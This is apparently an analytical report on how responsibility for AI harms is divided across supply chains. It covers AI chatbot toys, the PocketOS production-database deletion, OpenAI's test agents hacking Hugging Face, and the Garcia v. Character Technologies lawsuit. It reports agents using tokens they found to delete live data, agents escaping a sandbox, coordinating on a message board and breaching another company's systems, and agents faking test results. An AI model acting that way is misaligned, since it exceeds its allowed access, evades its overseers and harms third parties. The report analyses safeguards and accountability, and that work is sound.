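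These testers face several limits. In written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), Common Sense Media objected that Meta's terms forbid users to override safety filters, which makes it impossible to check whether the filters work for teenagers. Test results can also go out of date, because a toy that relies on a hosted model can change after it is sold. The summary of *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* (Pendley, 2026) warns that a bear bought in November may be different by February. Testers may also have no manufacturer to report a problem to. When the BBC tested a plush toy for three-year-olds, the toy answered a question about sex with a message about self-harm, and nobody could find out who made it, according to *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026).

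### Who had to act

FoloToy could have prevented Kumma's failures by talking to the bear for an hour before selling it. OpenAI could have prevented those that involved GPT-4o by asking what FoloToy was making and setting stricter limits for a children's product. Both companies could also have noticed the failures, since FoloToy ran the service behind the bear and OpenAI monitors the requests developers send to its models. Instead, PIRG noticed them, despite having no role in the supply chain and no access to anyone's logs.

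OpenAI's contract gave FoloToy the duty to protect children, and public rules added little. The Toy Association, which represents about 850 manufacturers, points out that every toy sold in the United States must meet strict safety standards. Those standards work well for a hazard like lead, which a laboratory can measure and which may make up no more than 100 parts per million of a children's toy. No comparable limit exists for what a toy may talk about. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents* that, as of December 2026, no rules required safeguards against harmful conversations.

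FoloToy lost little. It halted sales briefly, spent a week on an audit and, if OpenAI is right, lost a supplier. OpenAI lost a small customer and some goodwill. If a child had followed Kumma's advice about matches, the family would have suffered the harm first. Whether it could have recovered anything from the model's supplier is the kind of question that the litigation over Character.AI and Google raises. On paper, FoloToy held most of the responsibility, but neither it nor OpenAI had found the problem and dealt with it before an outsider published it.

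A year later, retailers did more to restrict the toys than the model makers had. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys that PIRG flagged in its 2026 tests, according to Belsky (2026), *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. More than 150 organizations and experts then asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children. Amazon removed many more in early December and now requires brands to get its approval and meet extra safety and privacy standards, according to Giella (2026), *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*. The removals included toys from Curio and Miko, which had done better than Kumma in 2025. California will go further and ban sales of AI chatbot toys for four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

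A toy maker can't get around a retailer's ban by switching to another model, though it can still sell from its own website or on eBay, which had not adopted a ban like Amazon's. Amazon also has the advantage of seeing a toy's advertised age and price, as a parent would. But Fairplay's Rachel Franz said it was unclear how Amazon would decide which toys to approve, and she wanted child development experts to help design the process.

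## The PocketOS database: one deletion, four companies

An AI agent can do damage directly, unlike the toys, which could only talk. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental businesses with software for reservations, payments and customer records. Anthropic made the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor made the agent software, and Railway, a cloud company, stored the database. PocketOS had combined the three products.

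### Nine seconds on a Friday

Most of what is known comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X by PocketOS founder Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It found a login detail that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. To do that, it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorizes a program to use a service.

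The agent found a token in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single command to delete the volume that held the live database. Nine seconds later, the database and the backups in the same volume were gone.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had any record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. But Crane had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion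 and quotes a reply from him, so it is unclear why the recovery took until Sunday.

Reports differ on the date of the deletion. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. Crane describes a Friday afternoon, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, gives April 24.

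Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirmed the central facts: the agent had found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a live volume. Crane's account is the main evidence for the agent's original job, the token's purpose, the nine-second timing and the effects on customers.

Crane also published what he called the agent's confession. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models produce text from patterns and may write whatever seems likely to please the user. The agent's explanation, written after the deletion, is therefore weak evidence of what led to the command.

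In its confession, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requests them. Crane says this matches Cursor's documented instructions. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover deleting a database at a cloud company.

### What each company could have done

| Company | What it controlled | Its safeguard at the time | A change that would have prevented the loss |
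|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model's training and tests | Training and tests against destructive actions | A model that reliably stops and asks when a login fails |
| Cursor | Which commands the agent could run without approval | Approval by default, which users could turn off | Compulsory approval for commands that reach outside services |
| Railway | What a token could do, and how deletion worked | A 48-hour undo period in its dashboard, but not in its API | The same undo period in the API |
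| PocketOS | The token, the agent's settings and its own backups | Written safety rules for the agent | A token the agent could not read, or a recent backup at another company |

Anthropic had already seen part of this behavior. Its February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tests and known problems, describes a case from internal use. An employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched for a token, found one, and used it without asking, although it had information showing that the token belonged to someone else. The model also did better than its predecessor in a new set of more than a hundred coding scenarios, where it was more cautious about risky actions, including deleting data volumes.

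Both findings can be true, and a buyer who read only the test results would have been reassured. The GitHub example was on page 94, and a small rental software company was unlikely to read that far. Cursor was better placed to turn the warning into a stricter setting.

Newer models do much better on some of these tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic system card, reports that the final version of Mythos Preview failed a test for destructive actions in live systems 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for Opus 4.5. Even at 0.8%, an agent that met 100 situations like those in the test would have about a 55% chance of failing at least once.

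Cursor's documentation suggests that its software could have stopped the deletion. According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, terminal commands needed the user's approval by default, though users who accepted the risk could turn this off. Cursor also offered a sandbox, described in its *Agent Sandboxing*, where commands could read files on the computer but needed approval to reach the network. An agent in the sandbox could have found the token but could not have used it without approval.

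Crane does not say whether PocketOS had turned approval off, whether someone approved the command, or whether the safeguard failed. Knowing this would help more than any other missing fact in deciding how to divide the blame between Cursor and PocketOS. A safeguard failure is plausible, since Crane cites a Cursor employee who acknowledged in December 2025 that a bug had let an agent act against explicit instructions to stop.

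Railway had already built the safeguard that mattered most, a delay before deletion, but only for its dashboard. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* says that a user deleting something there had to be an administrator and pass a second login check if one was set up. Railway then emailed the administrators and waited 48 hours before destroying anything. Commands sent through the API skipped the wait because Railway reasoned that automated scripts relied on authorized commands running at once.

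Crane says every Railway token had unlimited power. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the steps for creating a token did not make this option obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. These limits restrict where a token works, not what it can do there, and PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to that project could probably still have deleted its database.

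### Why the blame is hard to divide

Any one of the changes in the table would have saved the data, even if the other three companies had behaved exactly as they did. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if company *i*'s safeguard holds and 0 if it fails. Then

loss = *L* × (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)(1 − *x*₃)(1 − *x*₄),

where *L* is the cost of losing the database. A single 1 makes the loss zero, which economists call a best-shot problem. If each company had to pay for the harm it could have prevented, the four bills would add up to 4*L*. Each company can also point to three others that could have prevented all of it.

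Considering only how hard each safeguard is to build, Railway had the best reason to act first. It already had an undo period, so extending it to the API took only days, whereas nobody knows how to train a model that never misuses a token. Dividing responsibility equally would be simple but would ignore this difference.

Knowledge of the risk was also divided among the companies. Anthropic knew that the model sometimes used tokens it came across. PocketOS knew, or could have known, that the file contained a token. Railway knew how much the token could do and that the API deleted data immediately. As far as the public record shows, nobody had put these facts together. Outsiders also had trouble telling the companies apart, and Leib's report for ABC News at one point describes Cursor as Railway's product.

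The rental businesses had no part in these choices. They had bought their software from PocketOS, so PocketOS is in much the same position toward them as Air Canada was toward Jake Moffatt. Whether PocketOS could pass the cost on to its suppliers is a separate question. Crane said he had contacted lawyers. In his post, he blamed Cursor and Railway and put off the question of the model maker's responsibility.

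### Why separate tests would have missed it

All the products could have passed their own tests the day before the deletion. Neumann and Singh (2026) explain why such tests miss failures of this kind in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. They call it a cascade when effects build up as parts of a system, often run by different companies, feed into one another.

In one example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's service classifies the combination as a mental health crisis, and a model writes a crisis response. The employer receives a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress, although no single part of the system has obviously failed.

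Neumann and Singh find that most audits examine either the model or the finished application. Model tests run under controlled conditions, without a particular customer's tools and data. Application tests usually treat the product as a black box, so they may reveal a bad result without showing which interaction caused it. They can also miss interactions with outside systems that the developer does not know about.

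Neumann and Singh's argument fits the PocketOS case well, though they don't discuss it. A test of Opus 4.6 alone could show that the model was fairly careful about deleting volumes. A test of Cursor on a sample project would probably have gone well, because sample projects don't contain forgotten tokens for live accounts. A test of Railway's API would have shown that a valid token and command deleted the right volume, as intended.

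The loss required at least five conditions: a failed login, a token the agent could read, sufficient permissions on that token, a command that could reach the network, and deletion that took effect immediately. These conditions can be present or absent in 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and only the combination with all five puts the database at risk. A tester who starts with none of them and introduces only one per test will never see the failure.

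Agents make this harder because they can choose tools while they work, a property Neumann and Singh call dynamism. Nobody at PocketOS had designed a connection between the staging job and Railway's delete command. The agent made that connection in the afternoon, so a system diagram drawn that morning would not have shown it.

Their paper is conceptual and proposes research directions, not a finished test. It also goes too far in calling unintended failures inevitable once parts interact in ways no single company can observe. Even if a failure is unavoidable, lasting damage can be prevented. A 48-hour undo period works equally well whether a tired engineer or an agent made the mistake, and Railway did not need to predict what the agent would do to provide one. Someone could have found the gap by comparing Railway's dashboard with its API.

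### Whether the customer was simply careless

Many people who read Crane's post blamed only him. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), covered the reaction for the French site Numerama. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter warned that choosing a better agent would not protect people who gave it the same access. Another mocked Crane's demand for a confirmation step, asking where anyone would type "DELETE" in an API.

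The critics are right about a lot. PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could read it, and it had no recent backup outside Railway. By Crane's own account, Railway had documented that wiping a volume deleted its backups. PocketOS should have checked this, because other businesses depend on the company every morning.

But the customer's carelessness does not excuse a supplier that could easily have expected it. Before the incident, Abdelwahab had written that accidental deletion "isn't a skill issue" and had blamed the tools. Railway's repair also removes the need for somewhere to type "DELETE", since an API can delay a deletion without asking anyone to confirm it. The delay protects every Railway customer, including those who have lost track of their tokens, while greater care by PocketOS would protect only its own data.

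### What the companies changed

Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token had caused the deletion by using an old part of the API that lacked the delay. Railway made all deletions through the API reversible for 48 hours and began delaying the deletion of backups. It also promised to make each token's permissions clearer. Abdelwahab disclosed that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. The deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, so PocketOS believed for two days that it had lost data that still existed.

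Cursor and Anthropic said much less. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). ABC News had asked both for comment, and Live Science was waiting for a reply from Anthropic.

Cursor changed its software a month later, though there is no clear evidence that the PocketOS deletion was the reason. Its new Auto-review mode, which VibecodeHQ dates to May 29, runs pre-approved commands immediately and other commands in a sandbox where possible. A second AI model reviews the rest and can allow a command, suggest another approach or ask the user. Auto-review was the default by late June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026).

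Auto-review might well have stopped the PocketOS command, but it also means a person approves fewer commands. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* warns users that the reviewing model makes mistakes and is "not a security boundary". Anthropic had introduced a similar reviewer in its agent software, Claude Code, as a research preview in March, a month before the deletion. PocketOS was running an Anthropic model through Cursor, so Claude Code's reviewer did not check the command.

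Such accidents can also happen when one company makes both the model and the agent software. In September 2026, Claude Code deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The developer had told it to change only a test copy, but a Windows feature that links one folder to another apparently led it to the real files, according to Riley Cross's *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (2026). In November, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages for William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude recovered them because Dropbox, a separate company, had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them.

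## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: a failure inside one company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test and run the monitoring, so the case shows how far integration helps.

The test measured hacking skill. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its commercial products to see the most the models could do. It meant the agents to stay inside its research environment, but they reached the internet and searched for the test's answers. Between July 11 and 13, without being told to by anyone at OpenAI, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data and code. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, did some. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,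 found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

### Warnings from May to July

In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI describes several earlier chances to notice that something was wrong. In late May, an internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5, after an internal service crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests two days later. The leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message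 board, which others at OpenAI had seen in May and June.

On July 16 Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It did not know who was responsible and had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

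Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites sources who told Reuters much the same. But in its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the activity.

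The technical report partly reconciles these accounts. An OpenAI alarm did go off on July 19, but it was triggered by a separate intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI connected that intrusion to the attack on Hugging Face the next day, when it contacted Hugging Face again and the two companies compared evidence. Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI therefore found its misbehaving agents without being told, but only after Hugging Face had stopped the attack, and it needed Hugging Face's records to confirm what the agents had done.

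Like Railway, OpenAI had a good safeguard but had not extended it to where it was needed. It used AI monitors to read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests, where they might have caught the agents sooner. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which it expanded after the attack, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test.

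### What California claims and what OpenAI concedes

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

The suit makes two kinds of claim. The first is under California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. The second is public nuisance, a claim that governments have traditionally used against hazards to a whole community, such as a polluted river. The state alleges that OpenAI's testing is such a hazard because it threatens any computer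 connected to the internet.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to end the nuisance, change its practices and pay civil penalties. Boone (2026) reports for the Associated Press, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices. The state is not asking for damages for Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

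No court has ruled on the claims. The state makes its factual allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for what a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved. OpenAI has conceded some of these allegations in its own publications.

| Subject | What California alleges | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack | It was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment | It should never have happened, but it took a rare and unexpected combination of events |
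| Earlier warnings | OpenAI ignored or missed them | With hindsight, some should have led to an earlier response |
| Cause | A culture that puts growth and speed before safety | Faults in training, gaps in safeguards and weak escalation of warnings |
| Other incidents | OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of agents over 80 times during testing | By July 28 it had found nothing else as severe or as large, though models had used a small number of accounts at other services |
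| Cooperation | OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and withheld details of incidents | It has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office and published detailed reports |

OpenAI's blog post of August 26 said that some warning signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while its technical report, published the same day, said they "could have". "Should have" is a much bigger concession in a dispute over whether OpenAI was careful enough.

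The figure of more than 80 incidents comes from the state's account of what OpenAI told it. It doesn't show how many of them affected anyone outside OpenAI, or whether a brief visit to a forbidden website counts the same as the attack on Hugging Face. The state complains that OpenAI has refused to provide the details that would answer these questions.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. There is good evidence that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR has also told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly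 on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Bonta said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

The reply is weak as a defense, though, because other companies' incidents do not explain why OpenAI continued its tests after June 27. It is stronger as an argument about policy, since a court order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to test their models in the same way.

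### One company to sue

Bonta told a press conference that "OpenAI is responsible" and rejected the idea of passing the blame to machines (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal). A coalition of 15 states also sent its questions to OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's complaint names only the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, plus a hundred placeholders for defendants the state might identify later. By contrast, a lawyer would have had to choose among four companies after the PocketOS deletion.

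Other companies contributed to the failure too. OpenAI's test environment included another company's software, and Hugging Face's systems had weaknesses. But OpenAI chose the software, turned off the safeguards and decided when to resume testing, so the state could sue OpenAI without first working out the other companies' share of the responsibility.

Proving the case may be harder than identifying the defendant, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Almost everything the public knows about OpenAI's decisions in May and June comes from OpenAI. After the PocketOS deletion, by contrast, the customer and the cloud company published competing accounts that outsiders could compare.

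The outside investigation was narrow. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, though the published investigation gives its scope as June 26 to July 13. The late-May warning fell outside both periods. The investigators were also studying the agents' behavior, while the biggest open question about responsibility is how the staff behaved. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

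### Teams that each saw a part

OpenAI's account of its own staff is much like the accounts of supply chains, and it seems an accountability horizon can also separate two teams at the same company. One team saw the agents communicating in May, and different people repaired the damage in July without knowing this. OpenAI explains that the agents' behavior did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognizing it could take several specialist teams. A security engineer who finds a compromised service will naturally repair it and fix the vulnerability, while someone who studies how models behave might have asked why agents with separate tasks were working together.

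Diffused responsibility doesn't explain everything, however. On June 27 the responders had traced the alarm to its source and knew about the message board, but the on-call staff then made a bad judgment. California's explanation, a culture that rewards speed, is different again, because such a culture could make people reluctant to stop a test even when they know it is their job. OpenAI could fix diffused responsibility by telling people who is in charge, but that would do much less about bad judgment or a culture of speed. The public evidence does not show how much each contributed, but poor communication must have played some part, because the June finding had still not reached the leaders of the response eight days later.

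OpenAI's remedies mostly concern communication and authority. It plans new rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. For the most severe alarms, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This resembles the role of the safety lead in the experiments with teams of agents.

An integrated company has an advantage here because its management can impose such rules, while four separate companies would have to negotiate them. OpenAI also acted fast once it understood what had happened. It blocked the hacking test on July 20 and stopped all training and use of the main research model on July 25. But on July 29 it had to shut down another version from the same family, which it had only just identified.

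This failure shows that integration does not guarantee that anyone will notice a problem in time. One case is not enough to judge whether integrated companies do better or worse than supply chains on average, because nobody knows how many similar failures either has caught. The agents were also part of an experiment with safeguards deliberately turned off, so the case is poor evidence of how well OpenAI monitors the products it sells.

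### Whether a neighbor notices more

Hugging Face had a big advantage over OpenAI in detecting the hacking because it had no innocent explanation for what it saw. OpenAI had assigned its agents to hack as a test, so an alarm about hacking was easy to dismiss there. Hugging Face also had its own data at risk.

Independence is valuable even if the neighbor is no better at spotting attacks. Suppose OpenAI misses an attack with probability *m*₁ and its neighbor misses it with probability *m*₂. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is

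*m*₁ × *m*₂.

If two monitors fail independently and each has a 30% chance of missing an attack, the chance that both miss it is 9%. Two monitors inside OpenAI could have the same individual miss rates, but one decision to leave a test unmonitored would switch off both, so the chance that both miss the attack could stay close to 30%.

But a neighbor usually notices late. Hugging Face couldn't see the warnings in May and June, and by the time it had something to detect, the agents were already attacking it. It could remove them from its own systems but could not turn them off at OpenAI. Some neighbors won't notice at all. OpenAI said in July that its models had also used accounts at four other services during the attack and that it was notifying service owners, which suggests that at least some of them didn't know. Hugging Face is an AI company with a security team and its own defensive agents,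 so it was probably much better at detecting the attack than a car rental business would have been.

An outside party that detects a problem also needs someone to report it to. Hugging Face published its warning without knowing whom to address, and OpenAI at first thought the problem was another company's. A comparison of evidence connected the two investigations four days after the warning. AI companies could shorten such delays by agreeing on a contact point where the victim of an attack by an unknown agent can ask each company to check its own tests.

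## Character.AI and Google: whether liability reaches the technology's supplier

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. She sued Character Technologies, the start-up behind Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional or famous characters. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, although Google did not sell the app.

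In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to decide whether the case could go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they would support a valid case, so the court worked from Garcia's account, which no trial has tested.

Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023, when app stores rated it suitable for children of 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. He became withdrawn and left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, but the therapist did not know about the app, and his parents did not know what the app was really like. He exchanged messages with one of the chatbots shortly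 before he died.

### What Google was alleged to have contributed

The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on LaMDA, a model trained to hold open-ended conversations, as engineers at Google. They wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. The two men left that November to found Character Technologies, which launched its app about a year later. Garcia alleged that they had begun work on the start-up while still at Google, and that its model "was invented and initially built at Google".

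Google became a supplier in a more ordinary sense in May 2023, when it began providing Character Technologies with cloud computing and specialized chips. In August 2024 it licensed the start-up's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Shazeer now helps lead work on Google's Gemini models. The deal cannot have contributed to Sewell's death, which came five months earlier, but it suggests how close the two companies were.

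Google disputed all this. In a statement reported in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, it called the companies "entirely separate" and denied having created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

### The rule for component makers

The last phrase of Google's statement matters because US law has a special rule for companies that make parts. The rule comes mainly from court decisions, while the EU's version is in its Product Liability Directive. The Supreme Court of Tennessee explained the US rule in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), after a metal press made by Komatsu crushed a worker's hand at a microwave oven factory in Memphis. The press had an infrared beam that should have stopped it when he reached in, but the beam had to be off because the production line's layout put a robot in its path. A federal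 trial court had found that the press itself was not unreasonably dangerous.

Under the rule, the supplier of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- The component was defective in itself, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in building the component into the product, this made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

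Designing a part specifically for the buyer's product, helping to redesign the product around the part, or playing a large role in choosing the part can count as substantial participation. Making a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about the part alone does not. According to an article for The Florida Bar, a supplier that falls outside both situations generally has no duty to warn people about the finished product either. Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* sets out the same rule for juries in California, where many AI companies are based.

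### Which claims against Google survived

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed only one of Garcia's claims, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She allowed claims including negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices to proceed. Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

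On negligence, Conway considered the defendants as a group. She looked at Google separately on three questions.

The first question was whether Google had supplied a component. Conway reasoned that Google had supplied nothing if Garcia meant only that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. Conway found these allegations enough to support substantial participation. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its words.

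The part about chips is the weaker half of this reasoning. Every AI start-up needs computing power, and a company that rents it out usually has no say in the product's design. Conway herself cited a case in which a manufacturer designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and a court still found no substantial participation. The allegation that Google built the original model is a better basis for liability, but Garcia would have had to prove it.

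Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. This claim requires that a company actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known. Conway thought Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA could support an inference that it knew Character.AI was defective. A jury might have disagreed, since Google could know the faults of its own model without knowing those of another company's app. Aiding and abetting also requires substantial help, which the Supreme Court had ruled Twitter did not give to terrorists who used the same service as everyone else. Google's cloud services, by contrast, had allegedly been tailored to Character Technologies' needs.

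The last question was whether Google had unfairly profited from Sewell. Conway ruled that a license to models trained on users' data was too indirect a benefit to support the claim, but that access to Sewell's own data could support it if Garcia proved that Google had such access.

### What the settlement left open

On January 7, 2026, the parties told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them", Dawn reported. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement covered Google, Character Technologies and both founders, who also settled four other cases. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed Garcia's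 case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

Because the case settled, no court has decided whether Google supplied any part of the model, whether the model was defective, or whether it caused Sewell's death. Other judges do not have to follow Conway's ruling on components, and no appeals court reviewed it. The public doesn't know how Google and Character Technologies divided the cost of the settlement, which would be its most informative detail about responsibility in this supply chain.

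The ruling may still give suppliers a reason to be careful, even if they expect to win in court. *USA Trends and Developments* (2026), by Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, who defend companies in such cases, warns that a defendant can win and still have to hand over records of its design decisions, tests and risk assessments.

### The rule applied to three suppliers

Google was an unusual supplier, since most model makers have a much simpler relationship with their customers. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Character.AI came out of Google, and Google later took part of it back.

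OpenAI offered the maker of the Kumma teddy bear the same hosted general model, GPT-4o, that it offered other developers. A family harmed by the bear would struggle to show that OpenAI had substantially participated in designing it, so they would probably have to argue that the model itself was defective. They could plausibly call safeguards that weaken in long conversations a defect, but not a willingness to discuss sex, which some products for adults need.

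The rule gives model makers a bad incentive. A model maker that asks customers nothing about their products is less likely to have actual knowledge of a danger, or to have participated in the design, than one that asks questions and helps customers build safely. Negligence law could partly correct this. In Florida, a company can owe a duty of care if it creates a foreseeable risk that it can control, and a company that hosts a model has some control because it can cut a customer off.

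Suppose a model maker fine-tunes a model for a bank's chatbot, which answers questions about loans. The maker's engineers choose the training examples, adjust the chatbot to suit the new model and test the two together. They have designed a part specifically for the bank's product, so the rule probably applies to the maker if the combination gives discriminatory advice. If the bank instead chooses the examples and the maker only runs the training, the maker can argue that it built the part to the bank's specifications, but it could still be liable for a defect in the model itself.

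Conway's remarks about public technology may not protect companies that publish open-weight models. She was not considering a finished model that anyone can download, and the case she relied on involved generic drug makers that had copied other companies' labels. Another court could decide that a downloaded model is a working part and hold its maker liable for defects it had when it was published. Substantial participation would be hard to show, because the maker often doesn't know who is using the model. If the customer has fine-tuned the model, an injured person would also have to show that the defect existed before the fine-tuning. This would probably require an expert with access to both versions, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's refusals.

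### Proposals to settle the shares in advance

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes dividing liability according to the choices people make at each stage of an AI system's life: deciding what the model should optimize for, training it, putting it into a product, and using it. Others have a duty to watch for harm afterwards. Each party's share would depend on how specifically it intended the kind of output that did the harm, and on what it knew or should have known. If a company accesses a model through the maker's service and strips its safeguards, some of the maker's share shifts to the company.

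This works well when someone removes safeguards on purpose. The bank that fine-tunes a model on polite letters is a harder case, because it weakens the safeguards without meaning to. Its share would depend on whether it should have known of the risk, but a model maker that sells fine-tuning should have known too. Hilbert has no formula for turning degrees of intention into percentages of liability, though the paper suggests borrowing from US law on toxic waste sites. Each contributor would then owe a share unless it could show otherwise, so the injured person wouldn't have to trace fault through the supply chain.

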